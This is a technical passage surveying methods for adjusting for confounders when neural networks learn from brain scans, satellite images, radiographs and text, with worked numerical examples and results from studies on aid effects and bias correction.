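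With a neural network, the analyst can subtract the part that the confounder predicts from either the last layer's features or the output. The resulting output is uncorrelated with the confounder but may still be wrong. In the worked example, the network has learned $2X$. The part that $Z$ predicts is $2Z$, and subtracting it leaves $2(X - Z)$. The correct residual effect is $X - Z$, so the slope is twice what it should be, because training inflated the coefficient on $X$ and subtracting a function of $Z$ doesn't change it.

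Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, considered images in which the label is a cause of the pixels, as when a cow in a field produces a picture of a cow. He regressed each feature on both the label and the confounder, then subtracted only the confounder's contribution. Suppose the confounder is the background, and a feature equals the label plus the background, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Regressing the feature on the background alone gives a coefficient of 1.5, and subtracting 1.5 times the background removes some of the label's signal. Including the label in the regression gives the correct coefficient of 1. The method requires the background of each test image but not its label.

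### Adding the confounder to the last layer

Pfeuffer and colleagues instead put the confounder into the model as a control variable, as an economist would in a regression. In the worked example, regressing $Y$ on both $X$ and $Z$ gives slopes of 1 and 2, which are correct. The corrections give quite different results:

| Method | Result in the worked example |
|---|---|
| Network given only $X$ | $2X$ |
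| $Z$ regressed out of that network's output | $2(X-Z)$ |
| Function of $X$ trained to be uncorrelated with every function of $Z$ | $0$ |
| $Z$ added as a control variable | $X$ (the direct effect) |
| $Z$ regressed out of the control-variable estimate | $X-Z$ (the residual effect) |

Adversarial training would ideally reach the zero in the third row if the second network used the whole sample. For an output $aX$, the average given $Z$ is $aZ$, which is zero for every $Z$ only if $a$ is zero. When the variables are normally distributed, a non-linear function of $X$ must also be zero to meet this condition.

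Simply feeding $Z$ to a deep network along with the scan often fails, because a flexible network can reproduce the contribution of $Z$ from the scan. The training data then determine the sum $f(X) + h(Z)$ but not how to divide it. Pfeuffer and colleagues get around this in stages:

1. They divide the data into parts, set one aside and train a network on the rest, without $Z$.
2. They run the held-out examples through the network and record the last layer's features.
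3. On those examples only, they fit a new last layer to the features and $Z$ together. A ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared coefficients to the error, keeps the many feature coefficients from growing too large.
4. They repeat this with each part held out in turn and average the results, a procedure called cross-fitting.

Using separate data for the two fits matters because a network's features already fit the outcomes it was trained on, including the part of those outcomes due to $Z$. To predict the outcome for a new scan, they average the model's output over the values of $Z$ in the training population.

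They first tested this on simulated images containing three patches, each with its own brightness. The first patch depended on $Z$ but did not affect the outcome, the second depended on $Z$ and did affect the outcome, and the third affected the outcome but was unrelated to $Z$. The correct weights were 0, 1 and 1. With their default settings, the best linear predictor based only on the image would have weights of 0.67, 1.67 and 1, so it would use the first patch even though that patch has no effect on the outcome.

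The simulations used 50 datasets for each setting and training sets of up to 25,600 images. The ordinary network's bias persisted as the training set grew, but the refitted model's error kept falling, whatever the strength of $Z$. A refit that allowed only a straight-line effect of $Z$ did poorly when the true effect was wave-shaped, and its bias in the estimated image effect grew with the sample size.

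The test on real scans used data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict high alcohol consumption, with age as the confounder. Sex was part of the intended signal here, unlike in the example above. Pfeuffer and colleagues resampled the training scans to strengthen the association between age and drinking, then measured AUC on scans resampled to remove it.

| Training data and correction | AUC on age-balanced scans |
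|---|---|
| Balanced data, no correction | 0.702 |
| Confounded data, no correction | 0.614 |
| Age as an extra input to the network | 0.612 |
| Age regressed out of the features, last layer refitted | 0.624 |
| All linear information about age erased from the features | 0.642 |
| Age as a control variable, same data for both fits | 0.635 |
| Age as a control variable, separate data for the two fits | 0.666 |
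| Age as a control variable, cross-fitting in three parts | 0.686 |

Cross-fitting recovered about four fifths of the loss. The closest competitor, at 0.672, retrained the last layer on subsets balanced for age and drinking, a method similar to reweighting that requires dividing age into bands. These results show that the corrected model ranks people better when age no longer helps. The evidence that its estimate of the scan's direct effect is right comes from the simulation, since nobody knows the true effect in real brains.

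The confounding in this experiment is a form of selection, because the resampling determined which combinations of age and drinking the sample included. The correction still works because age was recorded.

### Two theorems that seem to disagree

Pfeuffer and colleagues also proved that any output whose average is the same at every value of $Z$ is at least as close to the residual effect as to the direct effect. Decorrelation methods aim for such an output, so they usually miss the direct effect. Post hoc subtraction generally misses the residual effect too, as the factor of 2 in the example shows.

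Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026), in *DISCO*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They proved that a certain kind of independence between the prediction $\hat Y$ and a biasing attribute $B$ is sufficient for a stable predictor:

$$\hat Y \perp B \mid Y.$$

This means that among people with the same true label, the prediction carries no information about $B$. In their causal graph, the label influences the image, as when a disease alters the brain, and so does $B$. The label and $B$ may be associated because $B$ is a confounder, because it is a mediator that the label influences, or because selection on a collider has linked them.

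The central step of the proof is short. For a confounder, the spurious part of the difference between the predictions for labels $y_0$ and $y_1$ is

$$\sum_b P(\hat y \mid y_1, b)\,\big[P(b \mid y_0) - P(b \mid y_1)\big].$$

If the prediction is independent of $B$ given the label, the first factor is the same for every $b$ and can be taken out of the sum. The two probabilities in brackets each sum to 1 over $b$, so the total is zero. The part that runs through a mediator cancels in a similar way. Such a predictor has the same true and false positive rates in a population where the association between $B$ and the label is different, provided that both still affect the image in the same way.

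The theorems don't contradict each other, because they concern different kinds of independence. Suppose a disease affects 60 of every 100 old people and 20 of every 100 young people. A perfect detector flags people at exactly those rates, so its output is associated with age in the whole population. It still passes the test of Kavak and colleagues, because its output is not associated with age among the sick or among the healthy. A detector forced to flag both groups equally often makes at least 40 errors per 200 people. If it flags 40 in each group, it misses 20 sick old people and flags 20 healthy young ones. Zhao and colleagues found much the same in the adolescents' scans, where training the second network on everyone reduced accuracy. Pfeuffer and colleagues cite that work as an example of decorrelation, but their theorem covers only independence across the whole population, which Zhao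 and colleagues deliberately avoided.

The criterion of Kavak and colleagues also depends on the direction of causation. Their theorem assumes that the outcome causes the input, but in the worked example $X$ and $Z$ both contribute to the outcome $Y = X + 2Z$, which makes $Y$ a collider. Among units with the same outcome, a larger $X$ has to come with a smaller $Z$. The correct direct effect, $X$, therefore depends on $Z$ given $Y$, and their criterion would reject it.

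The control-variable method has the reverse problem when the label causes the image. Suppose a disease brightens a scan, and one type of scanner brightens it too. Among scans from the same type of scanner, brightness is evidence of disease, so the refitted model gives it a positive coefficient. Averaging the output over scanners does not change that coefficient, so healthy people scanned on the brighter type still get higher scores. The coefficient correctly estimates brightness's direct effect as Pfeuffer and colleagues define it, but a stable predictor would have to use the scanner's identity or find another sign of disease that the scanner does not affect.

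Heavy drinking can change the brain, and pre-existing differences in the brain might also make some people more likely to drink. A researcher who wants to know how alcohol misuse varies with anatomy at a fixed age and sex wants the direct effect. A researcher who wants to detect alcohol's effects on the brain in other populations has more reason to use independence given the label. If causation runs in both directions, neither theorem fully describes the situation.

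### Penalising dependence within each label

To apply their criterion, Kavak and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \cdot \text{dependence of } \hat Y \text{ on } B \text{ given } Y.$$

They measure the dependence with conditional distance correlation. It compares pairs of examples that have similar labels, and is large if pairs that differ more in $B$ also tend to differ more in their predictions. Unlike ordinary correlation, it detects non-linear relationships, and in the population it is zero only if the prediction and $B$ are independent given the label. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The network needs $B$ only during training.

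The obvious calculation for a batch of $n$ examples needs memory proportional to $n^3$. Of the two versions, DISCO$_m$ saves memory by computing the dependence around a random subset of the examples, while sDISCO rearranges the algebra to get the exact value with memory proportional to $n^2$.

Kavak and colleagues compared both with seven other methods on six datasets. The scores in the table are $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) for the first two datasets, balanced accuracy for the next three, and accuracy on the worst group for the last.

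| Task and biasing attribute | Source of the bias | No correction | DISCO$_m$ | sDISCO | Best other method | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a shape; its horizontal position | Confounder | 0.417 | 0.688 | 0.687 | 0.606 | 0.757 |
| Brightness of one blob; that of another | Mediator | 0.281 | 0.759 | 0.751 | 0.748 | 0.889 |
| Pose of a face; direction of the light | Selection | 0.607 | 0.804 | 0.770 | 0.708 | 0.976 |
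| Labelled sex; skin tone | Selection | 0.744 | 0.860 | 0.850 | 0.846 | 0.904 |
| Waterbird or landbird; background | Mediator | 0.730 | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.894 | 0.908 |
| Relation between two sentences; negation words | Association in the texts | 0.616 | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.755 | – |

On every dataset except the birds, at least one version of DISCO had the best score. Its lead was large for the shapes and the face poses, but small for the blobs, labelled sex and the sentences. On the five image datasets, DISCO$_m$ closed about half to four fifths of the gap between biased and unbiased training. It closed the least for face pose, where the researchers had kept only one in twenty of the images whose lighting did not match the pose, leaving few examples that went against the association. The results fit the theoretical claim that one penalty can handle confounders, mediators and selection.

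For the image datasets, Kavak and colleagues chose the settings of every method, including $\lambda$, on validation data without the bias. The comparison therefore depends on data that a hospital may not have. Without it, it would be harder to tell how strong the penalty should be.

Too strong a penalty can remove useful information along with the bias, since even a constant output satisfies the criterion. Kavak and colleagues checked for this by moving the simulated shapes and measuring how the predictions changed. When they moved a shape sideways, which should not affect the prediction, the average change was 0.058 for sDISCO and 0.064 for two competing methods, so all three had removed the shortcut about equally well. When they moved a shape vertically, $R^2$ was 0.72 for sDISCO and about 0.60 for the other two, so those two had lost more of the real signal.

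### When the scan gives the confounder away

Recording a confounder does not guarantee that an analyst can separate its effect from that of the scan. Pfeuffer and colleagues measure the difficulty with the maximal correlation $\rho$, which is the highest correlation between any function of $X$ and any function of $Z$. They prove that

$$\text{error in the scan's effect} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\rho^2} \times \text{error in the whole prediction},$$

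where both are mean squared errors and the second leaves out the unavoidable noise in the outcome. The factor appears because errors can cancel. If the model credits the scan with too much and the confounder with too little, the sum may still be nearly right. The factor is 1.3 when $\rho$ is 0.5, 5.3 when it is 0.9 and 50 when it is 0.99.

Sex is a difficult confounder by this measure. Zhao and colleagues' ordinary network identified the sex of adolescents from their scans with a balanced accuracy of 90.3%, which implies that $\rho$ is at least about 0.81 and the factor at least 2.9. If $Z$ is fully visible in $X$, as with a surgeon's ink mark beside a skin lesion, $\rho$ is 1 and no amount of data can separate the two direct effects. Decorrelation still recovers the residual effect in that case.

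Kavak and colleagues' method needs a different form of overlap, in which every value of the attribute occurs with every label. If every waterbird in the training set appears over water, we can't tell from the images whether the bird or the background matters. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn that no purely data-driven method is sure to work if all the patients are older than all the controls.

As with the misclassified kidney stones, errors in the recorded confounder leave some bias in place. Suppose the analyst in the worked example has only $Z$ plus independent noise of variance 1. Controlling for this measurement gives a slope of 1.67 on $X$, so it removes only a third of the bias. In the simulations of Pfeuffer and colleagues, this leftover bias did not shrink with more data. Unrecorded confounders are worse, since neither method can adjust for them. Kavak and colleagues illustrated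 this by training a network on shapes with two biasing attributes and penalising only one. The network became less sensitive to both, but some of the bias remained.

### "Deconfounding" on a collider

All these corrections take it for granted that the recorded variable is one the analyst ought to adjust for, which is wrong if it is a collider. Let $X$, $Y$ and $N$ be independent with variance 1, and let $C = X + Y + N$. The input has no relation to the outcome. But if the analyst adds $C$ as a control variable, the best prediction becomes

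$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, C] = \frac{C - X}{2}$$

when the variables are normal, and the input acquires a slope of $-0.5$. Regressing $C$ out of $X$ first does not help, since the remainder also predicts $Y$ with a slope of $-0.5$. A lower correlation between the features and $C$ would look like successful deconfounding, even though the procedure had introduced the bias.

The theorem of Kavak and colleagues covers colliders only when the collider is the selection that produced the dataset and $B$ is another variable on the path opened by that selection. In Berkson's hospital, $B$ would be the first disease and admission would be the collider. Their conditions exclude a recorded attribute that is a common effect of the label and the image.

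Researchers often can't tell whether a variable is a collider. *Attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder symptoms and brain morphology* examines the common practice of adjusting for IQ when relating brain structure to ADHD symptoms. In two large studies of children, symptoms were associated with a considerably smaller area of the brain after the adjustment. This would be expected if IQ were a confounder, but it could also happen if brain structure affects symptoms through IQ, or if brain structure and symptoms both affect IQ. In the last two cases, the adjustment would introduce bias. The paper recommends against routinely adjusting for IQ.

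The collider can also be visible in the scan. *Eliminating biasing signals in lung cancer images for prognosis predictions* simulates this with lung-cancer images and reports an estimated treatment effect of 1.00 without the collider, 0.65 in a regression that included it, and 0.66 from a network given the whole image.

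## Aid programmes and satellite images: correcting by reweighting

The corrections for brain scans worked only because somebody had recorded the confounder. Researchers who study foreign aid often have no such record. Donors decide where to build a road or support farmers partly based on local conditions, and the same conditions affect how wealthy residents are ten years later. In much of Africa, nobody kept village-level statistics on these conditions, but there are satellite images of the villages.

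Jerzak, Johansson and Daoud (2023), in *Integrating Earth Observation Data into Causal Inference*, used such images to estimate the effect of aid on wealth in Nigeria. Their causal graph has a back-door path through the local conditions, which nobody recorded but which the image may reveal:

$$\text{aid} \leftarrow \text{local conditions} \rightarrow \text{wealth}, \qquad \text{local conditions} \leftrightarrow \text{image}.$$

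The arrow has two heads because the conditions may have shaped the image, or officials may have inferred the conditions from an image. To block the path, Jerzak and colleagues reweighted the places so that those with and without aid had similar images.

### Inverse propensity weighting

Let $x$ be what the analyst knows about a place, and $e(x)$ its propensity score, the probability that such a place receives aid. Inverse propensity weighting counts each aided place $1/e(x)$ times and each unaided place $1/(1-e(x))$ times. If a place had a 20% chance of aid and received it, it counts five times, once for itself and once for each of the roughly four similar places that received nothing.

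To see why this works, write $T=1$ for aid and $Y$ for later wealth, and take the weighted average over the aided places:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{T\,Y}{e(X)}\right] = \sum_x P(x)\, e(x)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=1, X=x]}{e(x)} = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=1, X=x].$$

The propensity score cancels, leaving the adjustment formula from the kidney-stone example. If $x$ contains all the confounders, this formula gives the average wealth if every place received aid. The same steps with $(1-T)/(1-e(X))$ give the average if no place did, and subtracting this from the first average gives the average treatment effect. The cancellation requires overlap, since a kind of place that never receives aid contributes nothing to the left-hand side. The choice of $x$ also matters, because weighting on a collider opens the same path as adjusting for it. Similar weights can correct for who entered a sample,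 as a later case shows.

The method suits images because the whole image $x$ enters the calculation through one number. The analyst needs a network that predicts aid from the image, but doesn't need to model how the image relates to wealth.

Suppose half of all places have good farmland ($C=1$). Aid reaches 80% of these and 20% of the rest, and wealth is $2T + 10C$, so aid adds 2 points. Among aided places, 80% have good farmland, so their average wealth is $2 + 8 = 10$. Among unaided places only 20% do, and their average is 2. The raw difference is therefore 8, four times the true effect. Weighting on farmland corrects it:

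| Places | Share of all places | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aided, good farmland | 40% | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 50% |
| Aided, poor farmland | 10% | 1/0.2 = 5 | 50% |
| Unaided, good farmland | 10% | 1/0.2 = 5 | 50% |
| Unaided, poor farmland | 40% | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 50% |

Half of each weighted group now has good farmland. The averages become 7 and 5, and their difference is 2.

### What a noisy view of the confounder leaves behind

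An analyst with only an image has to infer the farmland from it. Suppose a feature $M$ of the image agrees with $C$ in 90% of places, and its errors are unrelated to who received aid. The propensity score is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$ when $M=1$ and 0.26 when $M=0$. After weighting with these scores, 64% of the aided group and 36% of the unaided group have good farmland. Their average outcomes are 8.4 and 3.6, so the estimated effect of aid is 4.8.

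A feature that is right nine times out of ten thus removes only about half of the bias. The reason is that aid itself carries information about the farmland. Among places where the image indicates good farmland, 97% of the aided ones really have it, but only 69% of the unaided ones do. The estimate improves slowly at first as the feature becomes more accurate:

| Agreement between image feature and farmland | Weighted estimate | Share of the bias remaining |
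|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 8.0 | 100% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 74% |
| 90% | 4.8 | 47% |
| 95% | 3.6 | 27% |
| 99% | 2.4 | 6% |
| 100% | 2.0 | 0% |

Analysts usually check whether the weighted groups have the same covariates. That check would not reveal the problem here, because both groups have $M=1$ in exactly half of their places.

Suppose instead that the officials never visited and worked only from the image, giving aid to 80% of the places where $M=1$ and 20% of the others. $M$ still agrees with the farmland only 90% of the time, but weighting on it now gives exactly 2, because $M$ lies on the only back-door path. An image that shows farmland poorly can therefore be good enough for adjustment, as long as it contains everything the officials acted on. Jerzak and colleagues point out that policymakers do consult maps and satellite images, particularly after disasters and wars. That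 makes the method more plausible for those decisions than for ones that depend on, say, a minister's home region.

They proved that adjusting for the image is enough if the confounder is an exact function of it, such as the presence of an object that the image always shows. Any confounder that is too small for the image's resolution, or invisible from above, violates this assumption.

### Testing the method on an invented effect

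Nobody knows the true effect of aid in Nigeria, so Jerzak and colleagues first attached invented treatments and outcomes to real satellite images. They used a convolutional network, which slides small grids of numbers called filters across an image and computes how well each patch matches each filter.

The simulated confounder $U$ was the best match anywhere in the image to a diagonal line, using a filter 9 pixels wide. It influenced both variables:

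$$P(T=1) = \mathrm{logistic}(\beta U + \text{noise}), \qquad Y = \gamma U + \tau T + \text{noise}.$$

A one-layer network then had to estimate the propensity score from the image without access to $U$. Jerzak and colleagues deliberately misspecified the network by giving its filter the wrong width, and they also blurred the images to as little as 12% of their original resolution.

The bias was smallest when the filter was the right width and the image was at full resolution. It grew when the filter was too wide, probably because the extra parameters let the network overfit. An earlier version of the work, *Estimating Causal Effects Under Image Confounding Bias* (Jerzak, Johansson and Daoud, 2022), instead varied the width of the true pattern and kept the network's filter at 8 pixels. The bias grew when the pattern was wider than the filter, but a filter wider than the pattern did little harm.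 Together, the experiments suggest that too narrow a filter misses the confounder, and that the harm from too wide a filter depends on the set-up.

Blurring the images increased the bias but also made the choice of width matter less, because there was less detail to misread. Even the blurriest images gave a better estimate than the raw difference. When the researchers added noise to $U$, so that the image no longer determined it, the bias rose towards that of the raw difference. The same happens in the farmland table as the agreement falls to 50%.

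### Aid and wealth in Nigeria

For the real data, the outcome was the 2018 International Wealth Index, a score from 0 to 100 that summarises 12 survey items, such as whether a household owns a phone and which public services it can use. The units were about 1,300 survey locations, each covering roughly 300 households. A location counted as treated if an aid project after 2003 lay within 7 kilometres of it, and 29% of locations were treated. The projects ranged from roads to help for small farmers.

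The images came from Landsat, an American satellite programme, and dated from 1998 to 2001. They had to predate the aid, because a later image could show a road that the project had built. A network with three convolutional layers predicted aid from each image, and it always did better than guessing that no place received any. Changing the filter width or the resolution made little difference, so the network seems to have relied on broad features of the landscape. It gave a particularly low probability of aid to Machina, a remote desert city, and a high one to Katsina, which is near a large, well-watered farming area.

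At every filter width, the weighted estimate of aid's effect was positive but smaller than the raw difference. Jerzak and colleagues suggest that donors may have favoured places already likely to grow. The direction of the change fits the farmland example, but it doesn't show how much bias remained.

One of their checks suggests that some did. Before weighting, the aided and unaided locations differed on average by 1.12 degrees of longitude and 1.13 degrees of latitude. Weighting reduced the longitude gap to 0.39 degrees. It reduced the latitude gap to 0.53 degrees but reversed its direction, so the weights had overcorrected. Northern Nigeria is considerably poorer than the south, so the remaining latitude gap could easily bias an estimate of wealth.

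The estimate also assumes that aid to one village does not affect others. If a new road also enriches unaided villages nearby, the unaided group is wealthier than it would have been without the aid, and the estimated effect is too small. Weighting on the image does not correct this bias.

### Chinese and World Bank projects in 36 countries

*Chinese vs. World Bank Development Projects* (Daoud, Conlin and Jerzak, 2025) is a much larger successor, covering 9,899 neighbourhoods in 36 African countries and projects from 2002 to 2013. It replaces the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. The network also receives a table of covariates, including population density, travel time to a city, conflict deaths and whether the country's leader was born in the region.

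The researchers estimated a separate effect for each funder and sector, such as health or transport, under several sets of controls. They then ran a regression on all 200 estimates to find out how much each set of controls changed them. Its coefficients imply the following typical effects, in points of the wealth index:

| What the analysis adjusts for | China | World Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.7 | 9.1 |
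| Covariates and district | 10.9 | 4.3 |
| Satellite image | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| Image, covariates and district | 8.4 | 1.8 |

The regression assumes that a given set of controls lowers the estimates for both funders by the same number of points, so the 6.6-point gap between them cannot vary with the controls. The image alone lowered the estimates more than the table of covariates did, and adding the table to the image changed them little. Daoud and colleagues conclude that earlier studies without images probably overestimated the benefits of aid.

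There is some independent support for the smaller estimates, though a smaller estimate is not necessarily less biased. The researchers compared each neighbourhood with itself in periods with and without a project. This removes every confounder that stays constant over time, whether or not it is visible in satellite images, but not confounders that change. The estimated effects of Chinese projects mostly stayed positive but shrank further, while those of World Bank projects were more often negative in some sectors and positive in others.

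The comparison between the funders is harder to trust than the general shrinkage. The networks predicted the locations of World Bank projects better than those of Chinese projects (average AUC of about 0.85 versus 0.77). Daoud and colleagues infer that China's choices depended more on politics, events and other factors that satellite images don't show. If so, adjusting for the images removes less of the confounding for China, and part of China's apparent advantage could be the remaining bias.

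Estimates for individual sectors are even less certain. The largest typical effect was 15 points, for Chinese emergency response, which is a very large gain for a project to produce within a few years. The researchers don't rule out confounding there. When they dropped one covariate, the neighbourhood's brightness at night, the estimates moved by a median of 2 points and by as much as 7.

Surveys rarely return to the same neighbourhood, so the study's outcome was wealth as predicted by another network from satellite images. A network trained on squared error outputs the average wealth of places that look alike, and these averages vary less than true wealth does. Effects estimated from predicted wealth can therefore be too small, especially if the benefit is hardly visible in the images. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025)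 addresses this problem for satellite-based poverty maps.

### Why deep networks give extreme weights

Inverse propensity weighting divides by the network's estimated chance of aid, so it is sensitive to errors that don't affect the network's accuracy as a classifier. Suppose 1,000 places each have a 2% chance of aid and 20 of them receive it. With the correct estimate, each of the 20 counts 50 times, and together they represent the 1,000. If an overconfident network puts the chance at 0.2%, each counts 500 times, and the same 20 represent 10,000 places. The network's accuracy is the same in both cases because it predicts "no aid" for all 1,000 places.

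A few large weights also waste data. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is a common measure of how much data remains useful. If 99 aided places have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 3.9, so their weighted average is about as stable as an equally weighted average of four places.

In *DeepMatch*, Kallus (2018) argues that deep networks make this problem much worse, because training tends to push their predicted probabilities towards 0 or 1. Analysts often respond by limiting the probabilities to a range such as 0.1 to 0.9, or by dividing by the sum of the weights, as Jerzak and colleagues did. Both steps stabilise the estimate, but with limited probabilities the weights no longer balance the groups exactly.

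Kallus instead chose the weights directly for balance and never estimated a propensity score. The target was the average effect among treated units, so each of the $n_1$ treated units keeps a weight of 1 and only the untreated ones need new weights $W_i$. Let $f_0(x)$ be the expected outcome without treatment. The bias of the weighted comparison is then

$$\frac{1}{n_1}\Big(\sum_{\text{treated}} f_0(X_i) - \sum_{\text{untreated}} W_i\, f_0(X_i)\Big).$$

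Nobody knows $f_0$, so the weights should make the difference small for every function that $f_0$ might plausibly be. DeepMatch does this with two networks trained against each other, much like the adversarial training for brain scans:

1. A discriminator network learns to distinguish treated units from reweighted untreated ones.
2. A weighting network changes the weights to make the discriminator's task harder, and pays a penalty for large weights.
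3. The two alternate until the discriminator can do no better.

If the best possible discriminator of a given design cannot distinguish the two groups, every function that such a network can represent has the same average in both. If $f_0$ is one of those functions, there is no bias.

Kallus tested this on two simulations. The typical errors (root mean squared error, where lower is better) were:

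| Method | Six numerical covariates | Images of digits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| The same, with normalised weights | 10.5 | 3.4 |
| Outcome regression with a network | 10.2 | 2.6 |
| DeepMatch, without and with the penalty on large weights | 4.3 and 4.0 | 2.4 and 2.6 |

DeepMatch was far better on the numerical covariates but hardly beat ordinary regression on the images, where propensity weighting was worse than no correction at all. The design of the image experiment helps to explain this. For digits from 0 to 4, the lightest 10% of images received the treatment, and for digits from 5 to 9, the lightest 90% did. There was overlap given the digit, which was the confounder, but none given the whole image, because digit and brightness together determined the treatment. A perfect propensity network would therefore have output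 only zeros and ones. Those extreme probabilities would have been correct, so better calibration would not have solved the problem.

### Dragonnet

A network can avoid some of this trouble by ignoring parts of the input that cannot confound. Something that influences wealth but not aid is harmless to leave out. Shi, Blei and Veitch used this idea in 2019 to design Dragonnet, whose three outputs share one representation $\phi(x)$. Two of them predict the outcome with and without treatment, $g(1,\phi)$ and $g(0,\phi)$, and the third predicts the propensity score. All three train together:

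$$\text{loss} = \big(Y - g(T,\phi(X))\big)^2 + \alpha \times \text{error in predicting } T \text{ from } \phi(X).$$

The second term trains the shared layers to keep information that helps predict the treatment, even if this makes the outcome predictions somewhat less accurate. The analyst can then average $g(1,\phi)-g(0,\phi)$ over all units, or combine the network's outputs in the doubly robust estimator described below. An optional third term in the loss adjusts the outcome predictions so that they work well in such an estimator.

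Sharing a representation doesn't guarantee overlap, though. Training the propensity output also encourages the network to keep features that predict the treatment but don't influence the outcome, such as the distance to a donor's office. Including these features doesn't reduce confounding, and it weakens overlap by pushing the propensity scores towards 0 and 1.

### Doubly robust estimation

Outcome regression relies on a model $\hat g(t,x)$ of the outcome, and weighting relies on a model $\hat e(x)$ of the treatment. The doubly robust estimator uses both. It starts with the regression's answer and uses the weights to correct the regression's errors, averaging the following over all units:

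$$\hat g(1,x) - \hat g(0,x) + \frac{T\,(Y-\hat g(1,x))}{\hat e(x)} - \frac{(1-T)\,(Y-\hat g(0,x))}{1-\hat e(x)}.$$

In the farmland example, an outcome model that ignores farmland predicts the raw averages, 10 with aid and 2 without. If the propensity scores are right, the weighted errors average $-3$ for aided places and $+3$ for unaided ones. Adding these to the predictions gives 7 and 5, and their difference is the right answer, 2. If instead the outcome model is right and the scores are all 0.5, there are no errors to weight and the answer is again 2. If both models ignore farmland, the estimate stays at 8, the difference between the raw averages.

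More generally, the error in the first of the two averages at a given $x$ is

$$\frac{\big(\hat g(1,x)-g(1,x)\big)\big(\hat e(x)-e(x)\big)}{\hat e(x)},$$

where $g$ and $e$ are the true functions. An outcome model that is 3 points off and a score that is 10% too high leave an error of only about 0.3 points. Two slowly learning networks can therefore give a precise estimate if the product of their errors shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of units. The formula still divides by $\hat e(x)$, so scores near zero remain a problem.

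The estimator does not protect against a confounder missing from $x$. If the analyst has only the noisy image feature $M$, perfect regression on $M$, perfect weighting on $M$, and the combination of the two all give 4.8. Agreement between regression and weighting suggests that both models fit well, but it does not show whether there is hidden confounding.

### Pretrained image and text features

Schulte and colleagues tested this estimator with features from pretrained networks. They started with 5,863 chest radiographs of children and dropped about a third so that each child appeared once. They passed the rest through a network trained on other radiographs, which gave 1,024 features per image. They also used film reviews, with 768 features per review from the language model BERT. They then invented treatments and outcomes. Children with pneumonia had a 70% chance of treatment and the others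 30%, pneumonia made the outcome worse, and the true effect of the treatment was 2. In the reviews, a positive verdict replaced pneumonia as the confounder.

The raw difference was far too low in both cases. The doubly robust estimator corrected this bias when simple linear and logistic models predicted the outcome and treatment from the features. Much of the bias remained when the estimator used random forests or the lasso (a linear model that sets most coefficients to zero), and when the analysts used outcome regression alone, even with the linear model.

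Schulte and colleagues attribute the failure of the lasso and the forests to how hidden layers represent information. A network multiplies its features by a matrix before using them, so rotating the features and applying the reverse rotation to the matrix would not change the output. A single feature therefore need not mean anything by itself. The lasso works well when a few features carry the information, and a decision tree splits on one feature at a time, but pneumonia can be hard to detect from any few features even when it is easy to detect from a combination of several hundred.

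Rotation doesn't change the number of directions in which the features really vary, which for the radiographs was about 12, far below 1,024. Schulte and colleagues proved that when this number is small and the outcome and treatment models are sufficiently smooth, neural networks can learn those models fast enough for valid confidence intervals. When they made the confounder a more complicated function of the radiographs, the doubly robust estimator had little bias when it used a neural network for the outcome model, and its intervals usually contained the true effect. The same kind of network used alone gave intervals that were too narrow.

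Pretraining also mattered. With 500 radiographs, pretrained features gave an unbiased estimate, but convolutional networks trained from scratch on the same images did not.

The setup was favourable because the confounder was a medical condition that shows clearly on a radiograph, and the treatment probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 ensured overlap. The main comparisons also used only five simulated datasets. Doctors in a hospital may act on information that the pretrained features leave out, and the estimate would then behave as in the farmland table.

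### Features that encode the treatment

Richer features are more likely to contain the confounders, but they can also contain the treatment. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) studies this problem in text. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a positive review makes readers more likely to buy a product. Product type is a confounder, because books and films may differ in both their reviews and their sales, so the researcher adjusts for a representation of the review. But words such as "loved" and "hated" define the treatment, and a good representation captures them. The representation then predicts the treatment almost perfectly, and no positive review has a negative counterpart with a similar representation.

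Neubrander and colleagues express this as a bound. Let $R$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the treatment from the representation. For any margin $\alpha$ below one half,

$$P\big(\alpha \le e \le 1-\alpha\big) \le \frac{R}{\alpha}.$$

The best classifier's chance of error on a document is the smaller of $e$ and $1-e$. That chance is at least $\alpha$ for every document inside the margin, so the average error $R$ must be at least $\alpha$ times the share of such documents. For example, with $\alpha = 0.1$, if a classifier is wrong 0.5% of the time, at most 5% of the documents can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

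High accuracy may therefore mean either that the confounders determine the treatment almost completely, in which case the question cannot be answered from the data, or that the features encode the treatment directly. To tell which is true, we need to know what in the text defines the treatment.

If an analyst does know this, they can delete the defining words before computing the representation. Neubrander and colleagues proved that deletion preserves overlap, provided that the remaining text is related to the treatment only through the confounders. They tested it on simulated documents with a topic model, which describes a document by the share of its words that belong to each of several topics. The true effect was 0.5:

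| Text that the topic model used | Scores outside 0.1–0.9 | Bias, propensity weighting | Bias, doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 99.98% | 0.090 | 0.020 |
| Defining words deleted | 1.7% | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Full text, treatment then erased from the features | almost none | 0.110 | 0.110 |

The raw difference had a bias of 0.110, so erasing the treatment from the features was no better than making no adjustment. The erasure removed everything a linear model could use to predict the treatment, including the confounders. Erasing age had helped the brain-scan classifier because age was the confounder there, whereas here the erased variable was the treatment.

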